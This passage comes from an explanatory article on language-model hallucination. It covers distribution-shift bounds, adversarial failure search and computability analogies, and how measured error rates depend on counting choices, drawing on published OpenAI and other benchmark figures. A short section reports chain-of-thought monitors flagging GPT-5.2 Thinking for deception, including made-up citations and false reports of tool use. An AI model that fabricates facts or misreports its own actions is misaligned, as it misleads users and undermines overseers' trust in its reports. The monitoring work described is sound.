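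In Guo and Li's experiments, small transformers learned 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models scored some strings they had never seen as highly as the learned ones, as the theory predicts, although the scores were more spread out than in the ideal solution. The models used about 12 percent more information than the theoretical minimum for their error levels. Guo and Li also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 random identification numbers or real book numbers. Over twelve runs, it used between 14 and 22 percent more information than the minimum.

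The theorem applies only to facts that have no pattern and that the model has to store in its own weights. An assistant that looks up card numbers in the bakery's customer file doesn't meet the second condition, since it can recognize every card in the file without storing any of the numbers in its weights.

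## What happens when the queries change

The memorizer's guarantee holds only if customers ask the same mix of questions as in the bakery's records. Suzuki and colleagues leave other cases outside their paper's scope.

Let ν be the distribution of the new customers' questions, and let E be the set of questions the chatbot gets wrong. If neither the chatbot nor the correct answers change, E stays the same, and the hallucination probability changes from μ(E) to ν(E).

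### Two bounds for new customers

Let R be the largest value of ν(s)/μ(s) over all questions s. No question is then more than R times as common as before, and adding up the wrong ones gives the ratio bound:

ν(E) = Σ ν(s) ≤ Σ R · μ(s) = R · μ(E), where both sums are over s in E.

It is the limiting case of a family of bounds for learners that face a new distribution, which Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) prove in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*.

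The distance bound uses the total variation distance d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν give to the same set of questions. Since E is one such set,

ν(E) ≤ μ(E) + d.

In *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) trace a bound of this kind for yes-or-no questions to 2007 work by Ben-David and colleagues. That version is looser because it defines the distance with an extra factor of 2.

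Suppose 1 percent of the questions customers ask the bakery's chatbot are about party orders, and the chatbot gets all of these wrong and everything else right. Then a magazine recommends the bakery for parties, and the share of questions about party orders rises to 10 percent. The hallucination probability also rises from 1 to 10 percent.

- R = 10, so the ratio bound is 10 × 1% = 10%.
- d = 10% − 1% = 9%, so the distance bound is 1% + 9% = 10%.

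Both bounds are exact here because all the errors are on questions that became more common. With the factor of 2, the distance bound would be 19 percent. If all the errors were on the other questions, the same change in customers would lower the hallucination probability from 1 percent to about 0.9 percent.

The bounds differ greatly when errors are very rare. With R = 10 and d = 9 percent as before, if the hallucination probability is one in a million for old customers, the ratio bound limits it to one in 100,000 for new customers, while the distance bound allows slightly more than 9 percent. The ratio bound therefore extends the positive theorem to new customers whenever R is finite. To bring the new customers' hallucination probability below ε, the bakery has to bring the old customers' below ε/R. With the power laws discussed earlier, a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as much data for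 an exponent of 2 and a million times as much for an exponent of 1.2.

The distance is also hard to measure. Redko and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate it from finite samples for arbitrary distributions, and *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) adds that it tends to be very large. For example, if customers choose evenly among a million questions and the bakery compares 1,000 questions from May with 1,000 from June, only one pair will match on average, so the two months will look almost completely different even if nothing has changed.

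Ben-David and colleagues proposed a distance that considers only the sets of questions on which two models of a given kind can disagree. Developers can estimate it from samples if the models are simple enough. It doesn't help with lookup tables, because two tables can disagree on any finite set of questions. If a chatbot has learned the correct rule for prices, no bound is needed, because the rule still gives correct answers when the queries change.

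### New questions and new answers

Suppose the bakery's records end in May, it starts selling cakes in June, and a fifth of the new questions are about cakes. These questions had probability zero under μ, so R is infinite and the ratio bound gives no information. The bounds in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) likewise require that every input possible under the new distribution also be possible under the old one.

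The distance bound still applies, and if the other questions keep their relative frequencies, d is 20 percent, so an old error of 1 percent can rise to at most 21 percent. The memorizer's new error is 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 20.8%. More records from before June reduce only the 0.8 percentage points that come from the other questions. Other learners have the same problem if the old records contain no clue to the price of cakes. Training data often contain no clue to the answers to questions about later events, so a language model has this problem too unless it can look up the answer.

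Time can also change the answers while the questions stay the same. If the price of a loaf rises from £3 to £4, customers may ask exactly what they asked before, but every stored price is now wrong. Suzuki and colleagues fix the ground truth once and remark that this ignores changes in what is acceptable over time. The 2007 theorem has an additional term for changed answers. For the chatbot, the corresponding bound is

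new error ≤ μ(E) + d + Pr(the chatbot's answer used to be acceptable but no longer is),

where the probability is over the new customers' questions. If only rye loaves become more expensive and 15 percent of questions concern rye, the last term is at most 15 percent. After a general price rise it can be close to 100 percent, even though d is zero.

### Questions people can't answer themselves

People may also ask a chatbot mainly about things they can't easily find out elsewhere. With the bakery's original customers, the chatbot that is right only for orders of up to 10 loaves has a hallucination probability of 1/1,024.

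Now the bakery puts up a sign with the prices of one to seven loaves, and customers who find their price there no longer ask the chatbot. Only 1 in 128 customers wants more than seven loaves, so the chatbot loses almost all its users. One in eight of those who remain wants more than 10 loaves and gets a wrong answer. The hallucination probability has risen to

(1/1,024) / (1/128) = 1/8,

or 12.5 percent. Here R is 128 and the ratio bound is exact, while d is 127/128 and the distance bound is useless.

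The sign has removed the correct answers without adding any wrong ones, so anyone who looks only at the error rate would conclude that the chatbot had become much worse.

The positive theorem applies again if the bakery trains the chatbot on questions that customers asked after the sign went up, because μ then reflects their choice. Their choice can also lower the error rate. If customers learn that the chatbot is bad at large orders and phone the bakery about those instead, the questions left for the chatbot are easier.

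### Common and rare topics in practice

The effect of a shift towards rare questions depends on how much worse models do on them. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) measured this for long texts about rivers, disasters and cars. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 for factual precision on the best-known subjects, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on the most obscure. A smaller Llama model dropped from 0.58 to 0.25 on rivers, from 0.72 to 0.43 on disasters and from 0.53 to 0.32 on cars, all in English.

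If we read these scores as shares of correct claims, GPT-5 was wrong on 12 to 26 percent of claims about well-known subjects and 37 to 50 percent of claims about obscure ones. Even if users switched entirely from well-known subjects to obscure ones, its error rate could rise at most about fourfold, from 12 to 50 percent. The tenfold rise in the party example is possible only because the chatbot makes no errors on common questions.

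Questions about obscure subjects might also be harder in other ways, which would exaggerate the effect of obscurity. *CommonWhy* (2026) controls for this by building its questions about well-known and lesser-known subjects from the same set of common-sense rules. Every model tested still did worse on the lesser-known subjects.

The effect isn't universal. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped subjects by how many statements the database Wikidata holds about them. DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose from 37 percent in the least documented group to 48 percent in the most documented. Llama 4 Scout's fell from 46 to 43 percent, although it produced only about 9 percent of the relevant facts in every group.

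Systems that look things up have similar trouble if their sources leave out rare subjects. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about images using Wikipedia and Wikidata. It was right 74 percent of the time about subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month, but 41 percent of the time about those with fewer than 100. The subject was missing from the sources in 26 percent of 1,200 failures.

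Errors on common and rare topics may also have different causes. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers to which two small models assigned a probability of at least 95 percent. The correct answer typically ranked fifth or sixth among the model's options for common facts, but 16th in one model and 42nd in the other for obscure facts. A better way of choosing among the options might therefore correct some errors on common facts, but would probably correct fewer on obscure ones.

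Most errors people meet could still concern popular subjects, even if models err more often on obscure ones. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), 95 percent of answers about the least popular subjects were wrong, as were 48 percent about the most popular. At those rates, if nine questions in ten concerned the most popular subjects and the rest the least popular, 82 percent of errors would be about popular subjects. The study also found that one kind of error occurred mostly on popular subjects, and suggests that it could make up much of what users encounter if they ask mainly about those subjects.

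### Searching for failures

Someone who wants the chatbot to fail needs only one question that it gets wrong. If he keeps asking that question, his hallucination probability is 100 percent. If one user in a thousand does this and the others ask as before, d is at most 0.1 percent, and the overall rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if he posts the question online and half of all users try it, at least half of all users get a wrong answer.

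Mansour and colleagues use a milder form of this behaviour to prove that their bounds are almost as tight as possible. They multiply the probability of every question the model answers wrongly by the same factor and reduce the probability of the others to compensate. In the party example, the factor is 10.

When users search for failures, it matters again whether failing inputs exist. A chatbot that errs only on "xq7??" can have a hallucination probability of zero under μ, but it fails for anyone who types that string. Theorem 8 guarantees that failing inputs exist for its own contrived ground truth. If we list the models in order of their program text, shortest first, the proof also identifies a failing input for each model, which is the model's own program text. This is because the model is wrong on every string from its row number onwards, and its row number is never greater than the position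 of its text in the list of all strings. For a large language model, that input would include all the weights and take up many gigabytes.

The halting problem is an example that nobody designed to defeat a particular model. Given the code of a model that predicts whether programs stop, we can write a program that runs the model on the program's own text, then runs forever if the model predicts it will stop and stops if the model predicts it will run forever. Anyone with the model's code can therefore construct a question it gets wrong, and can work out the correct answer from its prediction.

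Without such a construction, the difficulty of finding an error varies enormously. A searcher who draws questions from μ needs 1/HP attempts on average, which is a million if the hallucination probability is one in a million. He can do much better by trying unusual questions. The chatbot that misquotes every order above 20 loaves has about this hallucination probability, but he will find an error as soon as he asks for 1,000 loaves. At the other extreme, a chatbot might be wrong only on a single random string of 30 characters from a 27-symbol alphabet. There are about 9 × 10^42 such strings, and if the other answers give no hint, he can only try them one by one. The searcher also has to recognize an error, which is easy for bakery prices but not for questions whose answers he doesn't know.

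A proof that failing inputs exist doesn't settle which of these situations applies, and neither does a low hallucination probability under μ.

### Almost every program is easy, on one machine

Computer scientists have long studied how a problem's difficulty depends on the distribution of its inputs. No algorithm solves the halting problem for every program, but *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) proves that an algorithm can solve it for almost all programs of one standard kind.

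The programs run on a Turing machine, a simplified computer whose head moves along a tape and reads and writes 0s and 1s. The machine is always in one of n states, and for each state and symbol the program specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. The tape starts at a left end and continues forever to the right. If the head moves off the left end, the computation breaks off, and Hamkins and Miasnikov don't count this as halting. They treat all programs with n states as equally likely and let n grow.

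The head starts on the leftmost cell, so half of all programs send it off the tape in the first step. The others usually enter a new state, where the next move is equally likely to be left or right. The head therefore moves like a random walk, which is certain to reach the left end eventually. If n is large enough that states rarely repeat, the head falls off within five steps in about 69 percent of programs and within about 6,400 steps in 99 percent. The algorithm runs each program for up to n steps and checks whether it halts or the head falls off before a state repeats. As n grows, the share of programs this settles approaches 100 percent.

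The proof requires a tape with an end, because it relies on the head falling off. Hamkins and Miasnikov left open the case of a tape that is infinite in both directions, and it was still open in 2015, according to *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* by Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen. For machines with such a tape, Hamkins and Miasnikov could settle only the roughly 13.5 percent of programs that contain no instruction to halt. They also warn that if we count texts with syntax errors as programs that do nothing, almost every program in a language like C++ becomes trivial.

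Bienvenu and colleagues consider programming languages in which the shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest in any other language. In these languages, every algorithm for the halting problem gives a wrong answer, or none, on more than some fixed positive share of the programs of up to n bits, for all large n. The share may depend on the algorithm, and the theorem doesn't specify it. If an algorithm failed too rarely, one could use it to describe the number of halting programs in fewer bits than that number requires.

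Unlike the diagonal arguments about language models, this theorem derives a positive error rate from uncomputability. It is consistent with Theorem 21 because the distribution keeps shifting to longer programs, so any fixed table of right answers covers a shrinking share of them.

Outside the halting problem, these results are only an analogy for hallucination. Suppose we tested the bakery's chatbot on random strings of 100 characters, nearly all of which would be gibberish like "xq7??". A chatbot that always replied "Sorry, I can only quote prices" would have a hallucination probability close to zero on such strings, but it would be useless to anyone who wanted a price.

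### When the average is as bad as the worst case

A different choice of distribution has the opposite effect. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, use a distribution that favours inputs with short descriptions. It gives a string x the probability

u(x) = 2^(−K(x)),

where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. (Any probability left over goes to an extra "undefined" outcome.) A million copies of the letter a have a short description and so a fairly high probability, while a million random letters have a tiny one.

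This distribution is called universal because, for every distribution P that a program can compute, there is a constant c such that u(x) is at least P(x)/c for every string x. The constant is roughly 2 to the power of the number of bits needed to describe P.

Li and Vitanyi prove that under u, the average running time of any algorithm that always stops is the same as its worst running time, up to a constant factor. For each input length n, let T(n) be the longest running time, and let P put all the probability that u gives to length n on the first input that takes this long. A program can approximate P from below, so there is a constant c such that u gives every input at least 1/c of the probability that P gives it. The input chosen by P therefore has at least 1/c of u's probability for its length, so the average time is between T(n)/c and T(n).

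Li and Vitanyi's example is Quicksort, a method for sorting lists. On random lists of n items, its average time grows like n · log n. Its worst time grows like n² and typically occurs on lists that are already sorted. Sorted lists are easy to describe, so they have a high probability under u, and the average time under u also grows like n². Li and Vitanyi think this average is closer to practice than the average over random lists, since programs often have to sort lists that are already nearly in order.

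No program can compute u exactly. *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) shows that a time-limited version plays the same universal role among distributions that a program can sample efficiently, if certain problems are as hard as computer scientists believe. More generally, it remains unclear how far good average performance implies good worst-case performance. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an open problem for a large family of computational problems, even when average performance is good under every distribution that a program can sample efficiently.

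The theorem concerns running time, so applying it to hallucination is again an analogy. But the proof still works if we replace running time with a score of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and if the ground truth is computable. Then, at every length where a model gets at least one question wrong, its error rate under u is at least 1/c, where c is the same for all lengths.

How much this matters depends on how briefly we can describe the failures. "Every order above 20 loaves" is a short description, so c is moderate and such errors are far more common under u than with the bakery's original customers. If the only way to describe a model's failures is to specify all its weights, which may take billions of bits, c is about 2 to the power of the number of bits and the guaranteed error rate is practically zero.

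## Error rates measured on benchmarks and on real use

A measured error rate also depends on which questions the model is asked, whether errors are counted per answer or per claim, how refusals are treated, who judges correctness and whether the model may search the web. Depending on these choices, the same model can have an error rate of 5 percent or 50 percent.

### One set of answers, five rates

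Suppose the bakery tests its chatbot on 100 customer questions. The chatbot answers 60 correctly, answers 20 wrongly and replies "I don't know" to the other 20. Suppose also that each of its 80 answers makes five factual claims, and that each wrong answer contains exactly one false claim.

| What the bakery counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, out of all claims | 20/400 | 5% |
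| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 20/100 | 20% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions attempted | 20/80 | 25% |
| Questions without a correct answer | 40/100 | 40% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions without a correct answer | 20/40 | 50% |

The theorems' hallucination probability corresponds to the 20 percent if the ground truth includes "I don't know" as an acceptable answer, and to the 40 percent if it doesn't. The 20 percent is also the figure that a customer needs if she wants to know how often the chatbot will mislead her.

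The 50 percent measures how often the chatbot guesses when it doesn't have the right answer, and it can rise while the chatbot improves. If the bakery teaches it the answers to 15 of the 20 questions it declined, it still gives the same 20 wrong answers, but now out of only 25 questions it doesn't answer correctly, so the rate rises from 50 to 80 percent.

The error rate depends on the choice of questions as much as on the formula. If the bakery keeps the 40 questions its chatbot didn't answer correctly and only 10 of the others, the share of wrong answers doubles from 20 to 40 percent. A test made of questions that are hard for models raises the error rate in the same way.

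### Typical prompts and trivia questions

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on the tests they ran. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests of four models in August 2025 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search. Another AI model, also with web access, checked the responses for false claims. OpenAI also tested the four models without search on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers.

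GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons at length before it replies, replaced OpenAI's o3. The faster GPT-5 main replaced GPT-4o. The figures for ChatGPT prompts come from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | SimpleQA: wrong answers | ChatGPT prompts: wrong claims | ChatGPT prompts: responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 40% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
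| o3 | 46% | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 main | 47% | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 12.9% | 20.6% |

GPT-5 Thinking's error rate is about eight times as high on SimpleQA as on responses to ChatGPT prompts. From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, the error rate fell by 13 percent on SimpleQA but by 78 percent on responses to ChatGPT prompts. o3 does better than GPT-4o on SimpleQA but makes a major error in slightly more of its responses to ChatGPT prompts.

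The wrong claims include minor errors, while the last column counts only major ones. GPT-5 Thinking made an average of 7.2 correct claims per response. If OpenAI pooled the claims from all responses, a 4.5 percent error rate works out to about 34 wrong claims per 100 responses. Fewer than five of those 100 responses had a major error, so most of the wrong claims were probably minor.

Search explains part of the gap between SimpleQA and the ChatGPT prompts. OpenAI measured the share of claims that were wrong, with and without search, on two other public sets of prompts. LongFact asks for detailed answers about broad concepts or about specific objects, such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives the results with search, and its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives those without it.

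| Topic | GPT-5 Thinking, no search | GPT-5 Thinking, search | o3, no search | o3, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Specific objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

The judge was o3, which also marked its own answers. Any bias towards its own answers would have made o3 look better, so such bias can't explain why o3 did worse.

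Even without search, GPT-5 Thinking got only 3.7 percent of its biographical claims wrong, compared with 40 percent of its SimpleQA answers. Part of this difference arises because the first rate counts individual claims and the second counts whole answers. At the 3.7 percent rate, a biography with 30 claims would have at least one error about two-thirds of the time if errors were independent. The type of question also matters, because a biography can leave out a fact the model lacks, such as a birthday, while a SimpleQA question requires one particular fact, so a model that lacks it must guess or decline. Miao and Kearns found a similar difference between errors in free writing and errors on prompted facts.

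Many requests to ChatGPT don't ask for a particular fact. OpenAI names writing, coding and health as three of its most common uses. A user who wants a politer version of an e-mail gives the model few chances to get a fact wrong, so a SimpleQA score is a poor estimate of how often such a user encounters an error. The score is more relevant to someone who uses a model without search to look up obscure dates.

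### How good is the judge?

Suppose a share e of all claims is false. The judge catches a share c of the false claims and also wrongly flags a share f of the true ones. The measured error rate is then

measured rate = c · e + f · (1 − e).

If 2 percent of claims are false, and the judge catches 80 percent of those but also flags 3 percent of the true claims, the measured rate is 4.5 percent, the same as the rate measured for GPT-5 Thinking on ChatGPT prompts. About two-thirds of the flagged claims would then be true. False alarms are a particular problem when errors are rare, because there are so many true claims to flag by mistake. But a judge that catches half of the false claims and never flags a true one would also produce a measured rate of 4.5 percent if the real rate were 9 percent.

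OpenAI had people check claims independently, and they agreed with the judge 75 percent of the time. When OpenAI's staff looked at the disagreements, they found that the judge tended to catch more errors than the people did. This supports using the judge, but it doesn't establish how accurate the 4.5 percent figure is. The judge and the people disagreed on a quarter of the claims, so between them they must have marked at least a quarter as false. But the judge flagged only 4.5 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's claims, and the people apparently caught fewer errors than the judge, so the claims in the check were probably not a typical sample of that model's claims.

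Comparisons between models are more robust. If the judge has the same c and f for two models with error rates e₁ and e₂, the measured difference is

(c − f) · (e₁ − e₂).

The better model then still scores better as long as the judge is more likely to flag a false claim than a true one. The assumption that c and f are the same for both models can fail if, for example, one model's mistakes are harder to spot.

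### Two sets of figures for one model

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports results for GPT-5.2. OpenAI again used prompts that it described as representative of ChatGPT conversations, and an AI model with web access judged the answers. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 Thinking performed on par with its predecessors or slightly better. With search, its hallucination rate was below 1 percent in each of five fields: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events.

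The overall values below come from secondary sources. The first two columns are from Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%*, and the last is from a Mashable report relayed in the blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025).

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Hallucination rate without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
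| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

The last column probably also counts responses, because the blog post gives GPT-5.2's rate with search as 5.8 percent, the same as Aigazine's figure for responses with a major error. If so, GPT-5.1 was more reliable than GPT-5 when neither used search, but less reliable when both did.

GPT-5 Thinking was also in the August test, where 4.5 percent of its claims were wrong and 4.8 percent of its responses had a major error. In December, the figures were 1.1 and 7.3 percent. OpenAI notes that figures for older models come from their latest versions, but an update is unlikely to have cut the share of wrong claims by about three quarters while raising the share of responses with a major error.

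A change in the test is more plausible. If responses averaged about seven and a half claims, as in August, and 1.1 percent of claims were wrong, there would be about eight wrong claims per 100 responses, barely more than the number of responses with a major error. That would fit a stricter definition of a wrong claim that excluded most minor errors. Different prompts could also have changed both figures. Either way, GPT-5.2's 0.8 percent can't be compared with the 4.5 percent from August to measure four months of progress.

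The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. By Aigazine's figures, GPT-5.2 had 34 percent fewer responses with a major error than GPT-5.1, but only 21 percent fewer than GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that, with search and the highest reasoning setting, responses with errors were 30 percent less common for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1. OpenAI adds that it used other models to detect the errors, and that these models may make errors themselves.

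OpenAI also measured deception in real traffic from a trial of GPT-5.2 Thinking before its release. Automated monitors read the model's written reasoning and flagged 1.6 percent of cases as deceptive, compared with 7.7 percent for GPT-5.1. Deception here includes making up facts or citations and falsely reporting the use of tools. Honest mistakes don't count as deception, so the 1.6 percent figure doesn't estimate how often users received wrong answers.

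### From typical prompts to known failures

OpenAI's later tests rely more on difficult prompts. In both the *GPT-5.5 System Card* and the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, the only subsection on hallucination concerns cases that users flagged. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, again uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error that the user had reported. The gains were largest when the models had very little time to reason. OpenAI expects the absolute error rates in this test to be much higher than in ordinary use.

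OpenAI says it estimated how often GPT-5.5 would produce disallowed content by taking de-identified conversations that broadly represented recent use, having the new model write the last reply again, and labelling the results automatically. The same procedure with a fact-checking judge would estimate the hallucination rate on typical prompts. Outsiders can't easily produce such an estimate because the conversations are private.

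In August 2026 OpenAI updated its default ChatGPT models and tested them on three sets of prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the first set represents ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts, the second consists of conversations that users flagged, and the third consists of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. An AI model with web access judged the responses. The new versions made fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced.

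| Prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Many facts | about 60% fewer | about 30% fewer |
| Flagged by users | about 60% fewer | about 30% fewer |
| Medical, legal and financial | about 60% fewer | over 60% fewer |

Testing a new model on conversations flagged for an older model's errors can exaggerate progress. Suppose two models are equally good, each wrong on 10 percent of questions, and their errors are independent. The second model will be right on 90 percent of the questions that the first got wrong. Running the first model again on those questions removes this advantage only if its errors were random. If it always makes the same mistakes, it will get every one of them wrong again.

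The August 2026 figures show no sign of this effect. If it were strong, the new models should have improved more on flagged conversations than on those with many facts, but each improved by about the same amount on both. An earlier comparison doesn't show it either. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5 percent fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts, and 37.3 percent fewer on flagged conversations.

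Successive reductions like these add up quickly. GPT-5.3 Instant itself had 26.8 percent fewer hallucinations than its predecessor on prompts of the medical, legal and financial kind when it used the web, according to VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%*. If the prompts, judge and unit had stayed the same, the share of the original errors left in GPT-5.6 Sol would be

0.732 × 0.475 × 0.40 ≈ 0.14.

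That would be a large improvement, but a user can't tell from it how many errors to expect. An 86 percent reduction could be a fall from 50 to 7 percent or from 5 to 0.7 percent.

### Guessing and declining

On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers also depends on how often a model declines to answer. OpenAI reports the shares of right and wrong answers, and the model didn't attempt the remaining questions. The table adds two small models, GPT-5 Thinking mini and its predecessor o4-mini.

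| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, out of attempts | Wrong, out of questions without a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% | 89% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |

GPT-5 Thinking mini answers about as many questions correctly as o4-mini but gives only about a third as many wrong answers, because it declines to answer more than half the questions. If the ground truth doesn't accept refusals, they also count as hallucinations, and the hallucination probability is 78 percent for GPT-5 Thinking mini and 76 percent for o4-mini.

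Under Vempala's proposed scoring rule, with a penalty of 3 points per error, GPT-5 Thinking mini scores −56 points per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −201. The full GPT-5 Thinking scores −65, lower than GPT-5 Thinking mini, although it answers far more questions correctly. With a penalty of 1 point, the full model scores 15 and GPT-5 Thinking mini scores −4. The ranking of these two models therefore depends on how heavily the rule penalizes a false answer compared with no answer.

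The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the AA-Omniscience benchmark without web search and uses the rate in the last column. Partly wrong answers count in the denominator but not as hallucinations. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, the hallucination rates in 2026 were 85.53 percent for GPT-5.5, 49.87 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36.18 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

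The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so these figures do not mean that GPT-5.5 answers six questions in seven wrongly. Aigazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 Shows 50% Knowledge Accuracy but 89% Hallucination Rate* gives both of GPT-5.4's rates on AA-Omniscience. The model answered half the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 89 percent of the rest, or about 45 percent of all questions. This is still high, but the questions were chosen to test the limits of a model's knowledge.

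In an online discussion headed *GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more than MIT-licensed GLM-5.2*, one commenter similarly objected that the rate applies only to questions the model can't answer, so it doesn't measure the probability of meeting a hallucination in everyday use. That probability also depends on how often the user's questions exceed the model's knowledge and how closely they resemble the benchmark's. The objection is right, but the rate still indicates how much a user can rely on the model to admit that it doesn't know something, which is important for anyone who can't check the answer.

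The rate for OpenAI's models seems to have changed little. GPT-5 Thinking's was 89 percent on SimpleQA by the same formula, while GPT-5.4's was 89 percent and GPT-5.5's was 86 percent on AA-Omniscience. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks contain different questions. Claude Opus 4.7's much lower rate shows that a strong model can guess less often.

### Errors about what the user supplied

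A model can also make things up about a document it is given. Vectara's leaderboard, the source of the 3 to 5 percent in Scientific American, measures the share of models' document summaries that contain a hallucination. According to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*, this rate was 2.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 percent for xAI's Grok 4. These percentages look much better than the SimpleQA scores, but summarizing a document doesn't require the models to recall facts.

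*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic treats hallucinations about facts and hallucinations about the input as separate problems. OpenAI tested for the second problem by removing the images from questions about images. GPT-5.2 Thinking answered anyway in 54 percent of cases, and in 88.8 percent when the prompt set strict rules for the output, such as giving only an integer. GPT-5.1 Thinking answered in about 34 percent of cases with or without such rules.

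OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.2's result to a conflict between following the instructions and declining to answer. If the user demands only an integer and the image is missing, no output is acceptable under the formal definition unless the tester decides to accept "There is no image", which the user ruled out.

### What the theorems predicted

None of these error rates follows from the theorems. The diagonal arguments are compatible with every rate in the tables, including 0.8 and 88.8 percent. The positive theorem bounds only a memorizer's error rate, and none of the tested models is a memorizer.

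The calibration bound is easier to relate to measured error rates, because it contains quantities that developers could measure. Under the bound, the hallucination rate is at least the once-seen share of facts minus miscalibration, apart from small error terms. A measured hallucination rate therefore limits how far the once-seen share can exceed miscalibration. For GPT-5 Thinking's biographies without search, that limit would be about 3.7 percentage points if the bound's assumptions held. The limit doesn't determine either value, since a once-seen share of 5 percent with miscalibration of 2 percent would satisfy it, and so would 60 percent with 58 percent. The bound also concerns what a model writes without a prompt, while these biographies were written in response to requests.

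A test would require the developer to count how often each fact occurs in the training data and measure the model's miscalibration as the theorem defines it. Miao and Kearns could do this for small models because they made the training data themselves.

Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts is better at predicting which questions are hard. A biography contains many dates and places that follow no rule, whereas a model can explain a broad concept partly by general reasoning. Without search, both GPT-5 Thinking and o3 made more than three times as many errors in biographies as in explanations of concepts. With search, both still made more errors in biographies, but the gap was much smaller.

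The effect of search supports the same explanation. If a model errs because it lacks an arbitrary fact, looking the fact up should help a lot. Search removed 73 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's errors in biographies and 76 percent of o3's, but only 36 and 24 percent of their errors on concepts. These results don't show whether the missing facts were rare in the training data, as in the calibration theorem, or whether the model saw them often enough but lacked the memory to store them, as in Guo and Li's theorem. The biography and concept prompts also differ in other ways, including how specific an answer has to be.

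GPT-5 Thinking mini and o4-mini have similar knowledge but very different error rates, so much of o4-mini's error rate on SimpleQA comes from a readiness to guess, which training can change. This fits the claim by Kalai and colleagues that tests reward guessing, but it doesn't confirm that test scores caused the guessing, since the system card doesn't compare models trained for different scoring rules.

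Falling error rates are consistent with both the inevitability theorem and the positive theorem. The inevitability theorem sets no minimum rate, so the decline contradicts only a popular reading of it, that models can't improve much on their present rates.

The decline doesn't give the positive theorem much support either. The theorem's memorizer improves by storing more answers, so a model that improved the same way should answer more factual questions correctly without search. GPT-4o was wrong on 52 percent of SimpleQA questions and GPT-5 main on 47 percent. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 49 percent for the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model and 52 percent for the October version, the same as GPT-4o. On typical ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5 main had 44 percent fewer responses with a major error than GPT-4o. Most of that improvement must have come from something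 other than a larger store of facts, such as better use of search or more care about which claims to make.

Search is closer to the memorizer because it gives the model a huge table of stored text. With search, GPT-5 Thinking still got 0.7 to 1 percent of its claims wrong on the two public sets. The web, unlike the oracle of Shi and colleagues, contains errors, and the judge may also have made mistakes. Models copy imperfectly even when they have the whole source in front of them. A few percent of the summaries on Vectara's leaderboard contain something that the document doesn't, and neither the diagonal arguments nor the bounds for missing facts explain why.

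## When a rare error is rare enough

A model with a hallucination probability of one in a million may still fail on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki and colleagues concede that mathematics can't settle whether this matters in practice, and that the answer "can ultimately depend on the domain". They argue that such errors are often negligible, and point to information theory, where engineers accept codes that fail on a vast number of messages because those messages almost never occur.

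### A code that fails on almost everything

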